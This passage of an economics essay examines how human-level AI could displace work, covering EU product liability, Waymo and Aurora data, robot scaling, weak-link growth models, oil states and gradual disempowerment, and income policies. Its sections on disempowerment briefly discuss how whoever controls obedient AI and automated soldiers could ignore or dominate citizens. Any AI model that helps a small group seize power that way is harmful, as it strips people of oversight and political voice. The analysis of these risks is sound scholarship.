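Firms can make reviews more meaningful. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert, and an accounting firm could plant mistakes in some files in the same way. It could also give reviewers more time. If the accountant spent an hour on each file, the firm would need five accountants instead of one for 200 files. That is still a quarter of the original 20, but each file would cost $50 to review, so few firms would choose it unless an insurer or a regulator insisted.

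### Europe makes manufacturers answer

The European Union is shifting some of the responsibility to the companies that make AI. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if nobody was careless. The rules cover products that first reach the market on or after 9 December 2026, a date corrected by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

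Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape this liability to an injured person. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume that the product was defective once the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption.

The directive also weakens the moral crumple zone. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a defective AI makes a dangerous error and a doctor fails to notice it, an injured patient can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor under national law, but it can't use her signature to avoid compensating the patient.

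This matters much less for accountants, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses and so would not apply to Moffatt's airfare or a client's tax penalty. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their bank login will bear any losses themselves.

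The European Commission also proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back, while a leading center-right member argues that existing AI law is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Five days before the deadline for putting the product liability directive into national law, Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill to do so (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

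### Is the need for a person temporary?

Trammell, in the same conversation as Imas, replied that barriers like these are "transitional". He was thinking mainly of licensed professions and political roles such as judges and jurors. He argued that people have often changed their minds about which tasks require a human, and that societies that let AI do more will probably out-compete the others if AI is much more efficient.

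The history of cyber insurance supports him. About twenty years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced. They added exclusions and sold many more separate cyber policies. The worldwide cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Claims Journal. Lyons thinks AI is following the same pattern faster. But separate cyber policies were already on sale when the Insurance Services Office addressed cyber risk in its standard forms, whereas in August 2026 Rosanes found no policy approved by state regulators that would replace the missing AI cover. Cowbell's new AI policy is sold outside that approval system.

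Trammell also points out that a human can become the weak part of the process. If an AI works faster and more reliably than the person who has to approve its work, that person delays the result and may introduce mistakes. Clients might then pay extra to avoid the wait, even if they used to pay extra for a human signature.

Imas is probably right that accountability will slow automation for some years, especially where a mistake can kill someone. But accountability gives human workers little lasting protection from human-level AI. Insurers already cover accountants' mistakes, and they could cover an AI that made no more of them just as easily, apart from the risk that it fails for every client at once.

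## Driverless vehicles and robots: physical limits on automation

Human-level AI can drive a truck or fix a leaking pipe if it has a suitable machine to control. But somebody has to build each machine, supply it with energy and prepare the places where it works. Until there are enough machines, people will keep doing a lot of physical work that AI could do in principle.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now serves 14 American cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). In California it completed 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to regulators' data (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,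 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, counting even the slightest contact. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company now drives 50 million miles a quarter and has kept its safety advantage as it has grown. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo still accounts for only roughly one mile in 16,000.

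The cars still need some human help. Remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in California during the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. If each case took five minutes, that would be about 13,500 hours of work. Human drivers averaging 20 miles an hour would have needed about 1.7 million hours to cover the same distance. Remote help therefore seems to require less than 1% as much labor as driving, although Waymo also has to pay staff while they wait for the next problem. Other people clean, charge and repair the cars.

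Alphabet does not publish Waymo's cost per mile. It could be high partly because 47.9% of the miles in California were driven without a rider, so the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover almost two miles of driving. Hubbard suggests that there were so many empty miles because the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or because Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas.

Driverless cars may already be affecting human drivers. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), though the timing alone does not show that Waymo is the cause. Nationally, the effect on employment is bound to be small for now. Even if each of the 20,000 cars planned for 2027 replaced three full-time drivers, they would displace 60,000 jobs, or about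 0.04% of the US total.

### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks are several years behind driverless taxis. Aurora, a leading developer, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous trucks by June (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). Waymo covers that distance in less than a day. Aurora aimed to have more than 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year (*4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). Its earlier trucks carried an observer at a partner's request, but Aurora promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that a new model would run without one. That model went into service in July. The manufacturer Roush aims to equip trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

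Aurora's planned prices for self-driving trucks give some idea of what a machine driver will cost. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that the company wants to charge more than $2 a mile for a complete freight service, or more than $0.85 a mile to customers who supply the truck and subscribe only to the driving system. A human driver who costs $45 an hour, including benefits, and averages 50 miles an hour costs $0.90 a mile.

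At those prices, replacing the driver saves very little by itself. The larger advantage is that a driverless truck can run for more hours. Federal rules generally limit a trucker to 11 hours of driving between rests, so a truck that can run for 20 hours a day delivers almost twice as much freight for the same monthly payment, though someone still has to load and unload it.

These are target prices, and Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million.

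### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots matter because they could, in principle, work in buildings and with tools designed for people. Production is growing quickly, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a worldwide total of nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts from 19,100 to more than 30,000, and the head of a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 for China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Even the highest figure is small next to the world's roughly 4 billion workers.

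Most humanoid robots are not replacing workers yet. In February, a UBS analyst quoted in *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026) expected only a small proportion of the robots built in 2026 to do even simple tasks on their own outside entertainment and robot training. Manufacturers have since put some on trial factory lines.

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 of them in the first half of the year and had revenue of about $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, or less if some of the revenue came from other products. A $31,000 robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for three years would cost about $2.60 an hour, plus repairs and electricity. Few firms would hesitate to pay that for a robot that could do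 a warehouse worker's job, so the main obstacle today is the robots' limited skill.

More capable robots may cost more. An older estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* put the cost of a humanoid robot at about $100,000. The article projects that costs will fall by about 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would cut the cost to about $10,000.

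### Why software gets there first

Once an AI can do an accountant's work, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. A better driving program can also be installed in every car in a fleet at once, but expanding the service still requires building more cars and preparing cities for them. According to Herger's summary of Bloomberg's figures (*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026), Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and only dozens in Denver. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months this year, then gradually resumed.

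Adapting a machine to each workplace can cost more than the work is worth. Suppose five people in a workshop each earn $50,000 and spend 5% of their time inspecting parts. A camera system that did all the inspecting would save at most $12,500 a year. If it cost $100,000 to develop, the workshop would need at least eight years to recover the money.

Small savings like these are why a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, cited by Thompson and colleagues, estimated that people could stay cheaper than computer vision for decades. The study is now dated because general-purpose AI models can interpret pictures without special training for each task. The workshop might need little more than a camera and a subscription. Hardware is getting cheaper too, and Aurora expects its new equipment to cost less than half as much as the old. But the workshop would still need a robot arm or a person to take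 faulty parts off the line.

### How a bottleneck raises pay

If AI makes office work almost free while physical work still needs people, the pay for physical work could rise a great deal. Suppose total output is the harmonic mean of office work and physical work, the same formula that measured a team's competence in the fourteen-worker economy:

Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/z)

Here x is the amount of office work and z is the amount of physical work. People supply 100 hours of physical work throughout, and each hour produces one unit.

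| Office work | Total output | Hourly pay for physical work | Share of income for physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 200 | 133 | 0.89 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 1.65 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 2.00 | 100% |

Unlimited office work only doubles total output, because the amount of physical work stays the same. Physical workers' pay quadruples, and they end up with all the income. The value of an hour of office work falls from 0.50 to less than 0.02 when there are 1,000 units of office work. The labor share could therefore stay high even though half the workforce can no longer earn a living at its old job.

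Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this weak-link argument to a whole economy. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually people have almost no tasks left, but labor still receives about two-thirds of all income because Baumol's cost disease makes those few tasks very expensive. This result depends on the pace of automation, and the labor share can fall if automation goes faster.

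Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much weak links could slow growth. If machines do tasks that account for a share s of income, and become infinitely good at them, total output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Setting σ to 0.5 and s to one-half gives the doubling in the table. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes tasks even harder to substitute. At that value, output would rise by less than 20% if AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well.

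The answer depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, the same automation would more than triple output, and if it were 1, there would be no limit on output. Jones and Tonetti also had to estimate the pace of past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in which years, a step they call "heroic". Their forecasts are more useful as illustrations of how weak links work than as predictions.

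They simulate two rates of progress. If machines improve at their historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

In both simulations, labor's share of income eventually rises to 100% if people always do some essential tasks, such as rewiring an old building or comforting a confused patient at night, and falls to zero if machines take over every task. Human-level AI would probably lead to the second outcome, except where customers want or laws require a person. A shortage of robots can keep labor's share high only while the shortage lasts.

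Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI researchers' much higher ones. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Both sides could accept the table above and still disagree about how long people will keep doing physical work. Even a lasting bottleneck might allow a very large one-time increase in output, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out.

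### How quickly could factories build robots?

AI could help remove the bottleneck by designing robots, running factories and eventually controlling the robots that build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this would happen in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, perhaps through step-by-step instructions. The post's guess is that this would make each worker twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, while the number of people doing manual work doubled. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

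Robots would then take over the physical work. The post estimates that automated factories, with their machines and suppliers, could copy themselves in about a year using current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* looks instead at past surges in production, including mobilization for the Second World War and drone manufacturing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge would double production of four-legged robots every 5–8 months and of more established types of robot every 10–16 months.

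If the world builds about 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, ten doublings would raise production to about 50 million a year, somewhat more than half the number of motor vehicles the world now makes annually.

| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid shipments, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 5 months | 4 years |
| Wartime surge, four-legged robots | 5–8 months | 4–7 years |
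| Fully automated factories | 12 months | 10 years |
| Wartime surge, established robot types | 10–16 months | 8–13 years |

The fastest of these is the least reliable, because growing fivefold in a year is easy when starting from a few thousand robots, a point Epoch AI also makes about the humanoid trend. The wartime figures assume that governments or companies want robots as urgently as countries at war want weapons, which is plausible if a $31,000 machine can do a $50,000-a-year job. The estimate for automated factories assumes that AI and robots can already do all the work in them, so its ten years would begin only once they can.

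The time it takes to build factories could also slow automation. Epoch AI reports that a new factory usually takes 10–12 months to build in China, and sometimes as little as six, but more than two years in most Western countries. A country can't easily double its robot production every year if each new factory takes two years to build. Robots might speed up the building work, but not the planning disputes that can delay it.

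Tables of what industries buy from each other leave out some of these delays. A steelmaker's purchases of iron ore show how much ore it needs, but not how long it takes to open another mine. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) report in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* that China refines about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. China's government could therefore hold up production elsewhere.

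Energy probably limits AI's computing more than it limits robots' movements. If 100 million robots each used half a kilowatt for 4,000 hours a year, they would need 200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Candelon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency projection that this will reach about 950 by 2030, and report that shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and transformers are already constraining the agency's faster-growth scenarios. The same shortages could slow the automation of office work, as in Restrepo's compute-limited transition, and would leave fewer chips to control robots.

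These obstacles could easily add years to the estimates, and more in countries that are slow to build. But none of them is a reason to think people will keep doing physical work permanently. A delay of one or two decades after robots have the necessary skills seems a more reasonable guess than three years or a century.

### From the office to the building site

Higher pay for physical work would attract people who had lost office jobs, and their arrival would push that pay back down. In the example with 1,000 units of office work, suppose displaced office workers double the hours of physical work from 100 to 200. Hourly pay falls by 16%, from 1.65 to 1.39. If the workers also have to share the existing tools and vehicles, whose owners receive a third of the income from physical work, pay falls by about 28% instead.

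That would still leave physical workers much better off than they were before AI. However, the example treats all physical work as one job that anyone can do. A former accountant can't immediately start work as an electrician, and someone aged 60 with a bad back may never be able to lay bricks. The newcomers would crowd into jobs that need little training, such as deliveries, cleaning and warehouse work, where pay could fall much further. Experienced electricians would keep most of the gains until enough people had qualified to compete with them.

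*The Industrial Explosion* relies on this movement of workers when it assumes that twice as many people will do manual work. If AI can guide a beginner through each step of a repair, training would take less time and more people could move into manual work. The electrician's advantage would also shrink sooner.

Robots would eventually compete with all of them. A robot that did an electrician's job equally well for $4 an hour, including repairs and electricity, would cap a human electrician's pay at $4, unless robots were so scarce that they rented for far more than they cost. A 25-year-old who retrains during the shortage might therefore earn excellent pay for ten or fifteen years, then see it fall steeply well before retirement.

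## Oil states: political power when a government does not need workers

If enough electricians refuse to work and no machine can replace them, their government has to listen. Once robots can do their jobs, the government can ignore them much more safely, even if they still have incomes.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies treat ordinary people well mainly because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to provide good schools, roads and courts. It would have much less reason to do so if its revenue came from taxes on AI companies. The title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and slower growth than others.

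Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that governments need people to staff the army, the police and the civil service, and that these people can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Automated soldiers would not refuse orders unless somebody had designed them to. In this account, people lose influence gradually, even if no AI rebels.

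History does not support a claim that strong. In 1860, enslaved people in the American South grew the cotton that made up more than half of US exports, but being needed did not protect them. Most retired people no longer work, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them, take up more than a third of US federal spending. Protection seems to depend on whether people can withhold something the government wants, such as work, taxes, votes or obedience. Retired people can withhold their votes, while enslaved people could withhold very little.

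### Taxes and the labor share

How much a government depends on workers' taxes follows labor's share of income more closely than the number of jobs. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate. With the current labor share in American business, workers would pay 52.7% of the total. In the economy where people spend 30% of their income on human services, they would pay 21%. In the two-good economy with 4,000 AI-hours a day, they would pay 0.5%, even though everyone has a job.

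If bad schools or poor health then halved workers' incomes and left other incomes unchanged, the government would lose about 26% of its revenue in the first case, 10.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third. The loss would be a fiscal emergency in the first case but might go unnoticed in the third.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

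### Does oil hinder democracy?

Oil states are the closest existing test of the argument, because an oil field can fund a government while employing very few people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East and after he allowed for income and other differences. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the argument, since crops usually need far more workers than wells or mines. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross estimated that oil states were about 50% more likely than other countries to be autocracies.

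Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute that oil makes countries authoritarian. A country might be authoritarian for older reasons, such as weak courts, and also depend on oil because nothing else in its economy has prospered. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their tests suggested that they became less so.

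Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the long period as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Many governments then nationalized their oil industries, and after that oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely.

The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. According to Drago and Laine, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

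The dispute also shows why it matters who receives the profits. If AI companies keep most of the money, they gain the independence that oil gave to governments. A country with no AI companies could be even worse off, because it might lose the taxes its workers pay and have little AI income to tax instead.

Oil may even have helped some democracies. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that in very unequal countries, the rich fear elections less when the government can pay for public services with oil money instead of taxes on the wealthy. This benefit would carry over to AI only if governments owned a lot of the computing power. If private investors owned it, taxing AI would mean taxing the richest people in the country, who would have good reason to resist.

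### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Some autocrats share oil money generously. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor when their long-serving rulers took power in the 1970s, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

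*Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI, is therefore wrong to describe most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia as living in abject poverty. The citizens of these countries do lack political power. Saudis pay no income tax on their salaries and cannot vote for their national government.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south when he came to power, and he spent heavily on public services. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that fear of revolt would help people under AI. A ruler who shares money out of fear can stop once the fear passes, and surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

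*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian governments less secure, because they would have more unemployed and resentful citizens and would depend on AI agents that feel neither loyalty nor fear of punishment. The lack of loyalty and fear is a problem for a dictator whose AI is unreliable. But if the AI obeys him, he no longer needs loyalty, and resentful citizens endanger him only if they can still disrupt something.

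Norway is the hopeful case. It found its first large oil field in 1969, after more than six decades as a stable, independent democracy with competent officials and little corruption. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Norwegians have kept their voting rights and their courts, and they benefit from the oil money.

But about 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers. Norway shows that a well-run democracy can handle a very large income that takes few workers to produce, but not whether democracy would survive if the government did not need its citizens' work at all. Elections alone are not enough to prevent authoritarian rule. Venezuela combined oil with competitive elections for four decades before its government became authoritarian under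 Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

### Who could still strike?

Even an oil state needs some workers, and a small group of them can be very powerful. In late 1978, a strike by about 37,000 Iranian oil workers cut production from around 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. Only about one Iranian in a thousand took part, but the strike deprived the government of most of its income, and the Shah fled the country in January 1979. He also faced huge protests, so the strike was not the only cause.

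Restrepo ends his paper by noting that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working. "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," he writes. He is discussing meaning and purpose, but the remark also applies to strikes, since even a general strike in that world would barely reduce output.

A shortage of robots would give physical workers much more leverage. In the earlier example with 1,000 units of office work and 100 units of physical work, output falls by 48% if half the physical workers strike, but by only 8% if half the office work stops. About 45,000 American dockworkers used this kind of power in October 2024, when they closed ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a pay rise of about 62% over six years, followed by a contract that restricts automation.

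This leverage would last only while robots were scarce, and each strike would give employers another reason to buy them. Governments can also break strikes. In 1981 Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who were striking illegally, and supervisors and military staff kept many planes flying.

People who work because of comparative advantage gain almost no power by striking. If the repairer strikes, her customers can pay an AI the same $10 and lose almost nothing.

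Workers whom customers want because they are human are harder to replace, but they can't stop the rest of the economy by striking. If therapists walked out, their clients would miss them, but factories and data centers would run as usual. Teachers have more leverage today, partly because a school strike keeps parents home from work. The strike would be much less disruptive if the parents had no jobs.

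Drago and Laine argue that a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce may not want to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers. Families with enough money could hire teachers themselves, but other teaching jobs would depend on whether voters can still make the government pay for them.

Jobs that exist because of a law depend on political power even more directly. A strike by doctors is dangerous now, but if an AI could do their work safely, the government could end the strike by suspending the licensing rules. Utah has already kept its prescription pilot running over the objections of most of its medical licensing board. An accountant who refuses to sign off on an AI's work similarly loses leverage once her firm can insure the AI. A license or a required signature can preserve people's income if they already have enough votes to protect it, but it gives them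 little extra leverage.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts like Kulveit's for treating people as onlookers. He expects organized resistance well before AI can do everything, and he thinks displaced professionals may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation. One of his examples, the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, supports him. After 148 days, the writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios could not yet get good scripts without them. His older examples are less encouraging. The English workers who broke textile and threshing machines in the early nineteenth century did not keep the machines out for long.

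### Votes, property and courts

People who can't strike may still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, so political remedies can address many forms of disempowerment. This is a serious reply, because retired people already benefit a lot from elections without working. It is less reassuring in the long run, because a government that no longer needs anyone's cooperation could stop holding fair elections and lose much less by doing so.

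Votes could also survive but matter less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes officials who come to see human judgment as slow and expensive and hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills needed to challenge those decisions. Citizens would end up somewhat like the British monarch, who still approves every new law but has not refused one since 1708. The comparison is imperfect because the monarchy's loss of power was only partly gradual. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and replaced another.

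In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that this story is convincing only if AI does not do what people want or a small group takes power from everyone else. If AI does what people want and many people own some of it, they can use it to invest their savings, follow what their government is doing and organize against it. This is a good reason to worry more about who controls AI than about the loss of work itself. But the loss of work leaves the rest of the population with fewer ways to resist, which makes it easier for a small group to take control.

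Property is also less secure for people without wages. A worker who loses her savings can start again, whereas someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if a government seizes her shares or a court refuses to protect them. People who live on government payments have a similar problem. Governments usually depend on their citizens for money, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that such payments reverse this. Duvenaud expects many citizens would have to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying the government would be their only way to get a raise.

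### How the danger differs with full and partial displacement

Under full displacement, workers could no longer strike, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. People would have to rely on votes, property, courts and the threat of unrest, and automated police and soldiers could weaken that threat. Whoever controlled the AI could then ignore everyone else with few consequences, but might choose not to.

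Partial displacement can be nearly as dangerous as full displacement or much safer, depending on which work remains. If physical work is still a bottleneck, workers receive most of the country's income and can bring its economy to a halt. If the remaining jobs are mostly in therapy, hospitality and care, tens of millions of people could have work and decent pay while the government gets four-fifths of its revenue from the owners of AI. Employment figures would show little sign of the danger. Kulveit and colleagues call a situation like this "relative disempowerment", in which people stay prosperous but lose influence over the economy.

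People with jobs would still be better able than people without them to resist a government that threatened to cut their benefits. They would have coworkers to organize with and savings that let them hold out longer.

Speed matters in both cases. Norway made the first deposit into its oil fund in 1996, 27 years after discovering oil, so it had time to debate the rules. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years. A sudden collapse might make voters angry enough to act while they still have some power, but they would have to create new institutions in a crisis, and Norway's success is weak evidence that they could. Jedlička expects results to vary between countries and thinks the European Union may absorb the shock better because it has stronger protections for workers.

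Physical workers would have the most leverage in the years before robots become plentiful. They could use it to demand a lasting share of AI income for everyone, including the accountants and programmers who had already lost their jobs. But they might bargain only for themselves, as the dockworkers did in their contract.

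## Policies for income without wages

If wages no longer support most people, a government can tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else, or give everyone a share of the ownership. It has to prepare before anyone knows whether displacement will be full or partial, and a policy that works well in one case can be an expensive mistake in the other.

Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies with this uncertainty in mind, considering welfare, people's agency and democratic power, feasibility, and how well each policy would last across different scenarios. A research paper of the same name assesses 24 labor, welfare and tax policies in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labor. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, which should do reasonably well in any of these scenarios. The strategy centers on a negative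 income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

The paper used a group of AI agents to assess 24 policies. This makes it easy to apply the same criteria to each one, but the scores are weak evidence that any of the policies would work. No country has ever lost most of its paid work, so there are no outcomes to check the scores against. AI models also learn from much the same economics papers, so agents that agree may just be repeating one opinion.

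Any ranking of this kind depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose a negative income tax scores 8 for feasibility and 5 for agency, while public ownership of shares scores 4 and 8. If the two criteria count equally, the negative income tax ranks first, with an average of 6.5 to 6. If agency counts double, public ownership ranks first, with a weighted average of 6.7 to 6.

Jacobs and Imas work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the five that hold most of the world's AI compute. A tax on compute would cost their employer money, whereas the negative income tax they recommend leaves open who pays. Their recommendation may still be right, but it is worth comparing with the views of people who have less at stake. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, who work at universities in Warsaw and Vienna, favor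 spreading the ownership of capital or paying a basic income out of capital taxes. The two recommendations are compatible, because a capital tax could fund a negative income tax.

### How a negative income tax works

A negative income tax, an idea that goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the payment is $20,000 a year for someone with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $20,000 then receives $10,000, for a total of $30,000, and the payment reaches zero at $40,000 of earnings.

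The table applies this to the economy of 100 workers used earlier to compare jobs, pay and the labor share. Each person needs $20,000 a year to live, and the workers own nothing.

| Case | Total income | Yearly cost of payments | Cost as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 100 jobs at $60,000 | $10 million | $0 | 0% |
| Income grows sixfold, pay stays flat | $60 million | $0 | 0% |
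| Half the jobs disappear, remaining pay doubles | $10 million | $1 million | 10% |
| Income grows sixfold, pay collapses to $15,000 | $60 million | $1.25 million | 2.1% |
| Income grows sixfold, all jobs disappear | $60 million | $2 million | 3.3% |

When pay collapses to $15,000, a negative income tax gives each worker another $12,500, and she can live on the total. The payments respond to both lost jobs and low pay, so the government doesn't have to predict which will happen. This is the best argument for putting the policy at the center of a plan. But the policy does nothing when pay stays flat and the owners' income soars, so it would not restore the influence that workers lose when their share of income and taxes shrinks.

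The guarantee also has to rise with the economy. A fixed payment worth a fifth of average income would be worth a fiftieth after 24 years of 10% growth. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying payments to capital income, and they expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount and recovers it from richer people through taxes. With matching tax rates, it leaves each person with the same income as a negative income tax would. The money reaches people sooner because nobody has to report a lost job first, but the government has to collect and pay out much more of it. Paying $20,000 to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $5.4 trillion a year, about as much as the federal government now collects in all taxes.

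Either policy raises reservation wages. Someone who works 2,000 hours at $2 an hour earns $4,000 but loses $2,000 of her negative income tax payment, so she might well turn the job down. According to *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025), research suggests that generous support usually discourages work only a little, and the concern matters less if jobs are permanently scarce. Basic income experiments have also mostly found small effects, but they probably understate the effect of a permanent program, since few people would give up a career for payments that end in two years.

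How much this matters depends on what the lost work is worth. The loss would be tiny in the two-good economy with 4,000 AI-hours a day, but large if the economy lost even a few physical workers during a shortage.

### Help with finding the next job

Retraining and wage insurance help people who can find another job that pays enough to live on. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered it to workers aged 50 and over, paying half the lost pay up to a limit. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 would get $4,000 a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which found that this kind of support shortened unemployment by almost four months on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000.

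This is good evidence for wage insurance when a trade or region loses its jobs. Wage insurance would do nothing for young programmers who can't get a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

Retraining is most valuable when AI has made office work cheap and physical workers are still scarce. A two-year course that retrained an accountant as an electrician could then repay its cost many times over. But if robots could do an electrician's job by the time she qualified, her two years and the government's money would have been wasted.

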